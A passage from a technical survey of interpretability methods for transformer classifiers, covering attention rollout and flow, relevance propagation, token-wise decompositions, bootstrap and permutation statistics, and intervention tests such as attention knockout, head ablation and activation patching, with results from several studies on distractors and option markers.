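ExpNet had the highest F1 on every dataset. But on CoLA, random selection beat all twelve established methods, and the lower end of ExpNet's 95% interval (0.389) is barely above random selection's score. Part of ExpNet's lead may come from being able to vary how many tokens it marked, since the twelve methods had to mark a fixed number (15 on CoLA). On a measure that needs no cutoff, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

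An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model's output depended on, whether or not it looks sensible to people. An explanation can therefore agree with human judgment and still be unfaithful. For example, if a classifier detects hate speech by an irrelevant username that people never mark, a network trained on human rationales will learn to leave the username out of its explanations.

On HateXplain, ExpNet agreed best with people when it used only the last-layer attention weights from other tokens to [CLS]. However, these weights update only those other tokens, so changing them could not change an answer computed from [CLS].

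Fitting the combination to the effects of interventions, as AT2 does, is a better way to find out what a classifier's answers depend on than using agreement with people as the standard. Mihaila prefers agreement with people because tests that remove words create unnatural inputs, and a model may compensate for the missing words. Those problems are real, but agreement with people doesn't measure what the answers depend on.

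### Uncertainty across inputs

An average over inputs can hide large differences between them. The top contextual head scores 0.209 overall, but 0.290 in correct cases and 0.106 in wrong ones. A report should therefore give separate results for correct and incorrect answers, for each answer class and for different positions of the evidence. If a classifier has one marker per option, the rows of the chosen and the correct option also need separate averages, because the answer depends on the difference between the two options' scores.

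The independent observations are the inputs, not the individual shares. With 200 inputs, 448 heads give 89,600 shares per marker, but all the heads process the same 200 inputs. A bootstrap over inputs accounts for this. The analyst draws 200 inputs at random with replacement, keeps all the shares from each input together, and recalculates the complete measure, including any division. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

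If the same message appears in several versions, as in Khan and T's tests of position and length, the analyst should draw messages and keep all versions of each together. For a comparison between distractors and neutral filler, each draw should take a matched pair. The resulting interval covers variation between items but not between models. The error bars on the attention results of Xue and colleagues show only variation between four models.

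Choosing heads and measuring them on the same items exaggerates the result, because some heads will score high by chance. Zhu and colleagues split their 2,654 questions in half for this reason, and Xue and colleagues selected heads on separate conversations. Layer bands, K and learned coefficients also need to be chosen on separate items. All versions of a message must be on the same side of the split, or the test half will contain near-copies of the items used for selection.

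Testing every head creates a similar problem. If an analyst compares correct with incorrect answers in 448 heads at the 5% level, about 22 heads will show a significant difference even if no real difference exists. Dividing the 5% by 448 corrects for this but can be too strict when heads behave alike. A permutation test accounts for that similarity. The analyst shuffles the labels "correct" and "incorrect" among the items many times and each time records the largest difference in any head. To count as significant, a head's original difference should exceed at least 95% of these maxima.

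### A default report

A good default is to start by plotting each region's raw share by layer, averaged over heads and inputs, with bootstrap intervals. The plot should mark layers with restricted attention, such as Laya's local layers, and leave gaps at layers without a decision row.

Next, the report can show the spread over heads, either by giving the median, the middle half of the heads and the highest head for each layer, or with a grid that has one cell per head. If the analyst selected heads, the report should give their results on the held-out items alongside those of random heads from the same layers. The layers should match because selected heads often cluster in certain layers. For example, most of the contextual heads with scores above 0.1 were in layers 8 to 18 of 28, counting from zero.

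The single average comes last, with its formula, the order of operations and the number of heads and layers it covers.

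## Following information that reaches the decision token through other tokens

Attention shares group the decision token's attention by the position it falls on, even if that position holds content from other tokens. If a question token picks up content from a distractor in layer 5 and the decision token attends to that question token in layer 14, this attention counts toward the question's share.

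Such indirect routes may help explain why Laya stayed accurate when Khan and colleagues blocked its option markers from attending to the text. They can also bring a marker information from outside its sliding window. If the evidence is 100 tokens from a marker, a token halfway between them can attend to the evidence in one local layer, and the marker can attend to that token in the next.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

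*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two methods for estimating how much information from each input token reaches the decision token over all routes. Both treat the network as a graph whose nodes are the positions in each layer and whose edges are the attention weights between consecutive layers.

For attention rollout, the analyst first averages each layer's attention matrix over its heads, which gives a matrix W_l for layer l. The next step mixes this matrix with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual stream, through which each position keeps its previous state:

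A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer L down to the first gives the rollout:

rollout = A_L A_(L−1) … A_1

A route's weight is the product of the weights along it, and each entry of the rollout is the sum of the weights of all routes between two positions. The decision token's row contains one share for each input token, and the shares sum to one.

An analyst who wants only region shares can avoid storing the product. The program gives every position i a number m(i), which starts at 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and updates these numbers layer by layer:

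m_l(i) = Σⱼ A_l(i,j) m_(l−1)(j)

After layer l, m_l(i) estimates how much of the state at position i comes from the region. The value at the decision token after the last layer is the region's rollout share. This calculation needs the attention rows of all positions, but only for one layer at a time. It also needs an attention matrix in every layer, so it can't follow information through the linear-attention layers of a hybrid model.

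An example network has two layers and four tokens: a relevant token, a distractor, a question token and the decision token. In layer 1, the question token gives 0.40 of its attention to the distractor, 0.20 to the relevant token and 0.40 to itself, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the decision token gives 0.60 of its attention to the question token, 0.02 to the distractor, 0.08 to the relevant token and 0.30 to itself.

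After mixing with the identity matrix, the question token's state comes 20% from the distractor, 10% from the relevant token and 70% from the question itself. In layer 2, the decision token's weight on the question falls from 0.60 to 0.30, and the other weights change in the same way:

| Input token | Attention in layer 2 | Direct route | Route through the question | Rollout share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
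| Relevant | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Distractor | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Question | 0.60 | none | 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Decision token | 0.30 | 0.65 | none | 0.65 |

The decision token directly attends four times as much to the relevant token as to the distractor, but attention rollout assigns them 7% each. Most of the distractor's share reaches the decision token through the question.

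This tie depends on the assumption that attention and the residual stream each supply half of the new state. If attention supplied all of it, the distractor would lead with 26%, against 20% for the relevant token. If attention supplied only a fifth, the relevant token would lead with 2.1%, against 1.4% for the distractor. The real proportion depends on the vectors involved, so it varies between layers and tokens. For example, a head that attends mostly to an empty sink adds little, so half is probably too high for it. An analyst should therefore repeat the calculation with several proportions to check whether the regions change order.

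Attention flow uses the same graph but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the largest flow that can pass between it and the decision token. A route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows, and routes that share a pipe share its capacity. In the example, the distractor scores higher, with a flow of 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21, compared with 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 for the relevant token.

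Each token's flow is calculated separately, with the network's full capacity available to it, so the values are not shares of a total. The four flows in the example sum to 1.30. To score a region, the analyst has to compute one flow to all its tokens together, because adding separate flows could count the same capacity twice. Flow also takes much longer to compute than rollout. According to Abnar and Zuidema, doubling the input length multiplies the computation by about 4 for rollout and 16 for flow.

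### How well rollout predicts what matters

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small 6-layer transformer they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the verb depends on "key", and "cabinets" is a distractor. The model was right 96% of the time. They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word marker, measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared the resulting ranking of tokens with the attention from [CLS].

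The rank correlation in the last layer was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention in the first layer, where states don't yet contain content from other tokens, reached 0.69, so an analyst could have obtained nearly the same ranking in this model without following indirect routes.

The correlations with the size of the input gradients were much weaker for a realistic classifier. On 100 inputs to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT trained here to classify sentiment, they were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, compared with 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 in the verb model. Rollout includes information that reaches the decision token through other tokens, which the decision row misses, but it may still reveal little about which words a classifier's answer depends on.

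Decoders need a further correction because every later position can attend to the first tokens, which makes rollout and flow favour the beginning of the input. Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalising for the number of positions each token can attend to before applying either method.

Rollout uses only attention weights, so it leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, also lists residual paths as left out, but Abnar and Zuidema include them through the identity matrix, with a fixed weight. Rollout shares have no sign, so evidence for the correct option and a distractor that favours the wrong one can have the same share. The shares also stay the same whichever option the analyst wants to explain.

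### Adding gradients and relevance

In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) kept the multiplication through layers but replaced the attention weights with scores for a particular class, calculated with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP gives the class's output a relevance of 1 and works backwards, dividing the relevance at each layer among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. For example, if an output of 5 is the sum of 4 and 1, the two inputs get 80% and 20% of its relevance. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, but it can change where attention weights are multiplied by value vectors, so Chefer and colleagues rescale it there.

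For each head h in layer l, they then multiply the relevance R of every attention weight by G, the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. They set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix:

B_l = I + mean over h of (G_(l,h) ⊙ R_(l,h))⁺

relevance map = B_L B_(L−1) … B_1

The decision token's row of this product gives a score for each input token. This map of scores differs between classes, so an analyst can run the method once for the correct answer and once for the wrong answer that the classifier chose. A distractor that supports only the wrong answer may show up only in the second map.

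Chefer and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They removed pixels in order of relevance and averaged the accuracy between 10% and 90% removal. If a method ranks pixels well, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels go first and slowly when the least relevant go first:

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
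|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 24.0% | 45.6% |
| Attention rollout | 20.1% | 53.1% |
| Chefer and colleagues, last layer only | 18.0% | 52.4% |
| Chefer and colleagues, all layers | 17.0% | 54.2% |

The full method narrowly beat rollout on both tests. A version that used only the last layer came within 2 points of it, so most of the method's advantage over raw attention came from the gradients and relevance scores. On movie reviews, the method also agreed best with the words that people had marked, though this agreement does not measure faithfulness.

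AttnLRP, a method that Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, follows the relevance back to the input embeddings. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains how to do this in one backward pass, the calculation that normally produces gradients. The program changes the gradient rules at the attention layers, the normalisation layers and the nonlinear functions, then multiplies each component of a token's embedding x by its modified gradient g:

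r(j) = Σ_c x(j,c) g(j,c), summed over the components c

A region's relevance is the sum of r(j) over its tokens, and a negative sum means the region counts against the answer. AttnLRP also covers the feed-forward layers. Some early LRP programs for transformers left these out, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

### Splitting the decision token's state by source

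Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, split a decoder's final state exactly into one vector for each input token. This is possible because, once the attention weights are fixed, attention only forms weighted sums, so a program can carry each token's part through the layers separately. The nonlinear functions require an additional rule for dividing their output among the parts.

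If the margin is again the dot product of the final state with a vector u, the contribution of input token j is

D(j) = x(j) · u

where x(j) is the part of the final state that comes from token j. This is the direct effect d(j) extended to all layers and all routes. In the two-layer example, rollout gives the relevant token and the distractor 7% each. If the relevant token's part adds 0.9 to the margin and the distractor's subtracts 0.6, the decomposition reveals that the two work against each other.

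Oh and Schuler used their decomposition to remove single words from the final state and recalculate the next word's probability with only one pass through the model. The language models relied mainly on words that often occur together, and less on grammatical links and references to the same person or thing.

A distractor may change a question token's state so that later heads attend less to the evidence. Because the decomposition holds the attention weights fixed, it records this effect only as a smaller contribution from the evidence to the final state, not as part of the distractor's contribution.

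Gradients do include such changes, at least for small changes to the input. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, measure how far a tiny change in token j's embedding can move the final state y in a chosen direction v:

influence(j) = ‖vᵀ J(j)‖, where J(j) = ∂y / ∂x(j)

One backward pass gives the influence of every token. For the margin between two answers, v would be the vector u. Liu and colleagues also offer two directions that don't require a target answer. One is the direction in which a change in y alters the predicted probabilities most. The other is the direction of y itself, and a change along it affects the model's confidence. Influence is a length, so it shows how sensitive the output is to a token but not which answer the token makes more likely.

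### Comparing the methods in faithfulness tests

The largest gap between rollout and newer methods appears in a test by Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*. Their own method, MACS, scores an input token by how consistently it receives attention across layers. In each layer it takes the highest weight that any head gives the token, mixes it with a constant and multiplies the results:

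m_l(j) = 0.8 max over h of a(l,h,j) + 0.2

MACS(j) = m_1(j) × m_2(j) × … × m_L(j)

The constant prevents a single layer that gives a token no attention from erasing that token's score. When the model has already written part of its answer, MACS also spreads the attention on those words evenly over the input, to account roughly for indirect routes. Removing this step changed the method's score for finding the answer from 0.601 to 0.600.

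Lan and colleagues compared MACS with three other methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using 350 questions about short texts that contain the answer. One of them, AtMan, changes the attention scores for one token at a time and measures the effect on the output. To test faithfulness, they hid up to 20% of the text's tokens, either starting with the most important or with the least important according to each method. The faithfulness score measures how much better the model reproduced its original output in the second case:

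| Method | Finding the answer in the text | Faithfulness | Peak memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | not applicable | not applicable | 16.1 GB | 7.46 |
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 | not reported | not reported |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 | 42.6 GB | 3.04 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 | 16.3 GB | 1.66 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 | 24.1 GB | 3.49 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 | 18.0 GB | 5.69 |

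AttnLRP and MACS are about equally faithful, and both are much more faithful than rollout. Rollout may do poorly partly because Llama is a decoder, and in decoders rollout gives too much weight to the first tokens unless the analyst corrects for this. The memory and speed figures come from longer news articles. For rollout and AtMan, they cover only the articles that these methods could process, so their true memory use and running time are probably higher.

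The scores for finding the answer are harder to apply to classifiers. Lan and colleagues took the best score from any step of the model's response, which helps methods whose scores vary from step to step, but a classifier with one decision token has only one step. The strong result for MACS also doesn't show that indirect routes are unimportant, because when the answer is a phrase in the text, heads that find and copy it may be enough to rank it highly. A distractor that changes how the model represents the question might never receive such consistent attention.

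Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that differences in the scale of the scores can distort this kind of comparison. Some tests keep each token with a probability equal to its score, so a method with higher average scores keeps more of the input and may look better for that reason alone. Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected fraction of tokens. For example, with scores of 0.81 and 0.09, a test keeps 45% of the tokens on average. Setting α = 0.5 changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.3, which raises the average to 60%.

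They used this test on their own method, Grad-ELLM, which scores position j in a given layer as

H(j) = max(0, Σ_c w(c) λ(j) v(j,c))

Here v(j,c) is a component of the value vector, w(c) is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the same component of the attention output, and λ(j) is a rescaled query–key score that replaces the softmax weight. On Llama and Mistral models, Grad-ELLM did well when the test removed the tokens it ranked highest. When the test kept those tokens, no method was consistently best.

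Huang and Chan ran the test in two ways, letting the model recompute its attention after the change or keeping the original attention weights. Keeping the weights isolates the content that tokens supply, while recomputing them also includes the tokens' effect on where heads attend. A decomposition should match the results of removing tokens more closely when the attention weights are fixed.

Liu and colleagues tested Jacobian Scopes by replacing the 5%, 10% and 20% most influential tokens with zeros and measuring the drop in the log-probability of the correct next word. On two tasks and six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, their method matched or beat random removal and two established gradient methods. The versions that use no target answer did at least as well as those that do. That may not hold for a classifier whose input contains a distractor, where the analyst wants to separate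 text that supports one option from text that supports another.

These comparisons use different tasks and measures, so they don't give a single ranking. The methods also differ in what they include:

| Method | Routes through other tokens | Value vectors | Feed-forward parts | Support for or against an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout and flow | yes | no | no | neither |
| Chefer and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | support only |
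| AttnLRP | yes | yes | yes | both |
| Oh and Schuler | yes | yes | yes | both |
| Jacobian Scopes | yes | yes | yes | size of the effect only |
| Grad-ELLM | no | yes | later layers only | support only |
| MACS | only through generated words | no | no | neither |

Grad-ELLM credits each position with all the content it supplies, including content from other tokens, so like the decision row, it can't show which token the content originally came from. For a classifier with suspected distractors, AttnLRP or a vector decomposition is the better choice, because both trace information through intermediate tokens and keep the sign of each contribution. Rollout is still useful as a quick check for a possible route.

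### A distractor route through the question

Huynh and colleagues found strong evidence that distractors can affect an answer almost entirely through other tokens. They tested three vision-language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 9,052 questions, with and without irrelevant images. They repeated every question with its options in different positions and counted it as correct only if the model was right every time. By this measure, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70.7% without distractors to 51.4% with five.

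The decision token's attention shows little sign of this loss. Averaged over layers, the share that goes to images rises only from 3.6% to 5.1% when five distractors are added, although there are then six times as many image tokens. This share never exceeds 13% in any layer, and it increases only in the first four layers. Question tokens direct more of their attention to images, about 10 to 15%, and with five distractors most of that goes to the wrong images.

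Choosing the wrong image explains few of Qwen2.5-VL's errors. With five distractors, the model picked out the relevant image in 82 to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset. Averaged over the option orders, the distractors lowered its accuracy by 13.1 points, and naming the relevant image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of those points. When the model had chosen the right image, removing the others fully restored its accuracy.

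To locate the route, they blocked chosen attention connections in Qwen2.5-VL. They used 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly without distractors but got wrong with five. The table gives the proportion of these errors that each block repaired:

| Blocked connections | Layers 0–8 | Layers 9–17 | Layers 18–27 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From distractors to the decision token | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
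| From distractors to all later text, including the decision token | 19% | 47% | 7% | 57% |
| From distractors to everything except distractors | 34% | 56% | 7% | 76% |
| From all earlier tokens to each image | 29% | 10% | 3% | 12% |

Blocking the decision token from attending directly to the distractors repaired only 3% of the errors, even across all layers. Blocking all later text from attending to the distractors in layers 9 to 17 repaired 47%. These layers include layer 14, where the decision token attends most to the question, so the distractor content probably enters the later text in the middle layers and reaches the decision token from there.

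Huynh and colleagues also applied the blocks to 4,118 questions that the model answered correctly with and without distractors. In layers 9 to 17, blocking the distractors from all later text broke 5% of these answers, or about 200, while repairing about 1,090 errors. Blocking them only from the decision token broke 2%, about as many answers as it repaired. The last block in the table, which stops images from receiving information from each other, broke 57%. It also applies to the relevant image, and it leaves the route from distractors to text open.

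The control with black images measures how much of the loss comes from the extra length. Across the three models, five real distractors lowered accuracy by 13.3 points on average and five black images of the same size lowered it by 3.2, so content accounts for roughly three quarters of the loss. The proportion varies widely between datasets. In Qwen2.5-VL, extra length accounted for 1.7 of the 20.0 points lost on questions about object sizes, but 4.0 of the 5.2 points lost on a counting dataset.

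The strongest block cut every connection from distractors to other tokens in all layers, so no distractor content could reach the answer, yet 24% of the errors remained. Sequence length may also explain these errors, because the distractors still took up positions and changed the distance between the relevant image and the question.

Training experiments provide further evidence for the route. Huynh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to give similar answers with and without distractors, which raised its accuracy with five distractors from 51.4% to 67.0%. The training objective didn't include attention, but the question tokens' attention shifted from the distractors to the relevant image, mainly in layers 9 to 17. Ordinary training on the same examples caused a similar shift and raised accuracy to 64.1%. These changes fit the blocking results, but they don't show that the shift in attention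 caused the improvement.

Huynh and colleagues measured and blocked attention in only one of the three models. They also had no control that blocked an equal number of unrelated connections, even though blocking all later text removes far more connections than blocking the decision token alone. General disruption is unlikely to explain the 47%, because the damage rate was low, but some of the repaired answers may have been wrong by such a narrow margin that any small change could have reversed them.

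The block on later text also closes several possible routes at once. It covers the question, the answer options, the answer-format instruction, the template and the decision token, so any of these could have passed on the distractors' content. The direct route might matter more once the others are closed, because the same content could travel by direct and indirect routes. To separate these possibilities, an analyst would have to block each group of text tokens on its own, and then all of them except the decision token.

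## Testing by intervention whether the answer depends on a region

A region share describes a single run of the classifier. To test whether the answer depends on the region, the analyst has to change something and run the classifier again. One way is to use blocks, as Huynh and colleagues did. Their blocks repaired 3% of errors on the direct route and 47% when they covered all later text. The analyst can also disable heads, copy internal states from one run into another, or edit the text.

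### Four interventions

Attention knockout sets the scores of chosen connections to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. The analyst chooses the attending tokens, the tokens they may not attend to, the heads and the layers. If the blocked positions had a share B of a head's attention, each remaining weight grows to

a′(j) = a(j) / (1 − B)

In the billing example, blocking [CLS] from attending to "charged twice" removes 0.305 of its attention. The separator's share then rises from 0.605 to 0.870, and the distractor's from 0.060 to 0.087. Attention scores in later layers can also change, because the block alters the states used to compute them. Every row must keep at least one unblocked position, since softmax is undefined when every score is minus infinity.

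Head ablation replaces a head's output with a constant, either zeros or the head's average output over many positions. The average is usually the milder change because it removes only the part of the output that varies and keeps the constant part, which later layers normally receive.

Activation patching uses two runs that differ in some known way, such as a clean input and a corrupted one that leads to a different answer. The program copies chosen states from the clean run into the corrupted run. If m is the margin of the correct answer,

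restoration = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

If the margin is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after patching, then patching restores 4.5 of the 6 points lost, or 75%. Patching a state that is identical in both runs restores nothing, however much the answer depends on it.

An analyst can edit the text without access to the model's internals, replacing the region with neutral filler of the same length or with evidence for a different answer. The edit affects every route from the region to the answer at once, so it can't show which route mattered.

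| Intervention | What a changed answer shows | What an unchanged answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout | The answer depended on the blocked connections | The answer didn't need them while other routes were open |
| Head ablation | The answer depended on the head's output, whichever tokens it came from | The answer didn't need the head while the other heads worked |
| Activation patching | The copied states contain enough information to move the answer in that run | The relevant difference is not in those states at that layer, or other states override it |
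| Text replacement | The answer depends on the region by some route | The answer didn't need the region, perhaps because other text repeats its content |

### Side effects and controls

The interpretation in the middle column of the table is valid only if the answer changes because the region was lost, not because of a side effect such as redistributed attention. If the blocked region had 90% of a head's attention, every other weight grows tenfold, and the answer may change because the head now copies a distractor ten times as strongly. Setting the region's weights to zero after the softmax, without rescaling, leaves the other weights unchanged but shortens the head's output vector. If both methods give the same result, redistribution is an unlikely explanation.

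Interventions can also produce internal states unlike any the model met in training. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, asked models to name the fruit in a picture and then solve a math puzzle. At the step where a model was about to name the fruit, they blocked the image either from the current token alone or from all tokens after the image. The table gives the accuracy on the fruit:

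| Model | No block | Current token blocked | All later tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 65.1% | 6.4% | 31.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 64.9% | 33.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 64.8% | 36.1% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.3% | 46.7% | 28.5% |

The wider block lowered accuracy more in both 7-billion-parameter models, as expected if other tokens pass on image content. In the smallest model, the narrower block lowered accuracy far more, although it leaves more of that content available. This model often answered with nouns from the math puzzle, such as "money", especially under the narrower block, so its drop in accuracy reflects confusion as well as missing information. Correct guesses inflated the larger LLaVA model's 15.0% accuracy, because it tended to guess common fruits such as apples and bananas. Accuracy under a block should be compared with accuracy on inputs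 that lack the region altogether.

Compensation makes null results hard to interpret. If two sentences contain the same evidence, blocking either one alone may not change the answer, even though blocking both does. The same can happen with two heads or two layers.

Every knockout needs a control that blocks other connections in the same layers, to separate the effect of the region from side effects of the knockout. The control should cover about as many tokens and, if possible, about as much attention, so that it redistributes a similar amount of weight. For ablation, the control removes the same number of heads, chosen at random from the same layers.

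Gupta and colleagues also blocked the image only while the model wrote the words that introduce the fruit, and accuracy did not fall in any of the four models. In two models, they blocked the first template token, which gets high attention, at every step. Accuracy on the fruit rose from 64.9% to 71.1% in one and from 64.8% to 67.0% in the other, so blocking a token that gets high attention doesn't necessarily lower accuracy.

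Some heads affect almost any output. *Characterize Then Distill* ablated heads at places in ordinary prose where the model was not choosing a medical code, and measured the effect on the margin for a randomly chosen letter. Of 1,600 heads, 309 had a significant positive effect and 282 a significant negative one. The study therefore subtracted this baseline from each head's effect on real code choices.

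A block on an empty set of connections is a further check. It should change nothing, and any difference it produces is numerical noise.

### Option names and descriptions in Laya

The knockouts that Khan and colleagues ran on their version of Laya include such controls. The table gives the results for their 320 test items, with each name either moved onto another option's description or left in its original place:

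| Blocked connections, layers 14 to 17 | Follows the misplaced name | Accuracy with the original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| Marker to its own name | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| Marker to its own description | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| Marker to the other options | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| Marker to the question | 66.6% | 90.9% |
| Marker to the text to be judged | 67.5% | 90.3% |
| Name to its description | 71.9% | 89.7% |

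The text makes up 38.5% of the input, while an option's own name and description together make up 2.5%, so blocking the text removes many more connections than blocking the name. The question also gets more attention than the name. Yet the two controls, blocking the text and blocking the question, had little effect, so general disruption and redistributed attention are poor explanations for the fall to 16.2%.

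Khan and colleagues selected layers and heads using questions about departments and topics, then tested them on questions about hardware failures and sentiment, where the block still lowered the rate from 75.0% to 19.4%. Blocking layer 16 alone lowered the rate on all 320 items by 41.2 points, but no single layer had as large an effect as the four together.

Blocking the descriptions made the model follow the misplaced name more often, so names and descriptions have competing effects on the answer when they conflict. When they support the same answer, either can be enough, which explains why blocking the names in layers 14 to 17 left accuracy on the full set of 951 questions at 86.5%, against 86.4% without the block. Khan and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting the descriptions, and the same block then lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5%. The model was therefore using the names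 all along, but could rely on the descriptions when the names were blocked.

Compensation also hid the role of names in a version of Laya whose training data included examples with names shifted onto wrong descriptions. This model followed the misplaced name in only 11.2% of items, but the rate rose to 55.9% when Khan and colleagues blocked its markers from attending to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17. The low initial rate therefore didn't show that the model had stopped using names.

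Patching supports the same location. Khan and colleagues copied states from the run with the original names into the run with the misplaced names. The table gives the restoration on the failure and sentiment questions:

| Copied states | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 3% | 14% | 70% | 96% | 100% |
| Names | 87% | 86% | 66% | 21% | 0% |
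| Text to be judged | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Correcting the names works until around layer 16, when the markers have picked up the names' content. After that, only correcting the markers helps. Both runs contained the same text, so there was almost nothing to restore there, and the zeros for the text don't show that it is irrelevant. Testing the text by patching would require a second run with a different message and a different correct answer.

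### Why attention matched the effect by layer and not by head

In Laya, attention to the names correlated with the effect of blocking that attention across groups of layers (0.73), but not with the effect of disabling single heads (0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.11). This difference may not mean that attention is informative about layers but useless for heads, because the interventions also differed. Blocking cut only the connections from markers to names, in all heads at once, while disabling a head removed everything it contributes, including content from other tokens.

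A head can affect the score while giving little or no attention to the names at the marker. Of the 20 heads whose ablation most reduced the misplaced name's lead over the correct description, 16 gave the names 2.4% of their attention or less. One head in layer 15 gave them 0.0%, yet ablating it reduced the lead by 3.70 points, compared with 3.81 for the top head, which gave them 71.8%. The layer-15 head may prepare the content of the names before the markers pick it up, or process it afterwards. A fairer comparison would block only the connections to the names, one head at a time.

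Redundancy among heads further weakens the single-head test. Disabling any one head changed the rate by at most 8.8 points. Disabling the ten highest-ranked heads lowered it from 75.0% to 66.9% on the failure and sentiment questions, while disabling ten random heads lowered it only to 73.6%. Disabling the top 80 heads lowered the rate to 29.4%, but accuracy with the original names also fell, from 90.3% to 41.9%. With 80 random heads disabled, accuracy was still 85.2%. The top 80 heads clearly do more than process names, so the lower rate partly reflects general damage to the classifier.

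### How the judged text still reaches the answer

Accuracy stayed at 90.3% when Khan and colleagues blocked the markers from attending to the judged text in all 28 encoder layers, although that text receives a quarter to a third of the markers' attention in some layers.

Information from the text could still reach the markers through other tokens in the encoder, or directly in the option head, the two layers after the encoder. In an ordinary run, 19.2% of the markers' attention in the first of these two layers goes to the text.

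Khan and colleagues tested the option head by skipping it and sending the encoder's final marker states straight to the scoring step. Accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 89.4%, so in an ordinary run the markers already contain nearly all the information needed for scoring when they leave the encoder. But the researchers never skipped the option head while also blocking the markers' attention to the text. The option head may therefore have supplied the text's information when that attention was blocked in the encoder. Repeating the full block with the option head skipped would settle this. If accuracy stayed near 90%, other tokens in the encoder must have passed the text's information to the markers.

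The study is a preprint about one architecture, and its synthetic questions are short and use only four sets of options, so the routes may differ in longer documents. Guessing where to look also seems unreliable, since nine of the twelve predictions that Khan and colleagues wrote down in advance failed. They had expected the markers to pick up names in layers 0 to 7, but blocking the connections there changed the rate by at most 0.6 points.

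### Blocking what a single head attends to

*Characterize Then Distill* found a much closer link between a head's attention and its effect. The language model Qwen3-14B assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, with a list of 5,651 codes in the prompt. A code's first letter stands for a broad clinical area, so the model chooses an area when it writes that letter. Ablating the eight heads most important to this choice removed 62% of the margin, while ablating eight random heads removed none.

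The study then took individual heads and blocked, only at the token where the model made its choice, the text that each attended to most characteristically. All other heads ran as usual. As a control, it blocked the same number of tokens from list entries for other areas, or from mentions of other codes. The losses are averages, in units of log-probability:

| Head | Blocked text | Attention to that text | Margin lost, head ablated | Margin lost, text blocked | Margin lost, control | Part of the head's effect removed (median) |
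|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 26, head 36 | List entries for the chosen area | 47% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 33% |
| Layer 28, head 21 | List entries for the chosen area | 45% | 0.28 | 0.41 | −0.01 | 70% |
| Layer 30, head 11 | Earlier mentions of a similar code | 33% | 0.27 | 0.44 | −0.01 | 100% |

The contrast with the control is strong evidence that these heads affect the answer through the text they attend to. For two of the heads, blocking the text hurt performance more on average than ablating the whole head. A likely reason is that a blocked head redistributes its attention and copies something else in place of the missing text, while an ablated head outputs a neutral average.

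Removing a head's whole effect is still a small change to the model. The median margin for the first letter was 6.02, so a loss of 0.25 or 0.41 would rarely change which letter the model writes. Attention also did not predict which heads were important. Among the 16 most important heads for the first letter, importance was uncorrelated with lift towards the chosen area's entries (0.00). The most important head gave 84% of its attention to the model's own reasoning. Heads that worked against the chosen letter attended to the entries almost as selectively as those that supported it, with lifts of 3.1 and 3.5.

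Text edits in the same study gave less clear results. Replacing an earlier mention of a similar code with filler lowered the margin by 1.02 on average, compared with 1.14 for an unrelated code and 1.04 for a code from the same area. The edits therefore can't show that the identity of the similar code mattered, since any disruption of the text might have the same effect.

In a second edit, the study removed the words in the discharge summary that distinguished the chosen code from the similar one. The margin fell by 0.054, which was not significantly more than when matched words were removed. The reasoning had usually already restated the evidence, so the original words were no longer necessary. A deletion test can fail in the same way if a classifier's input contains both a document and its summary.

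### Masking text or vectors added to a model

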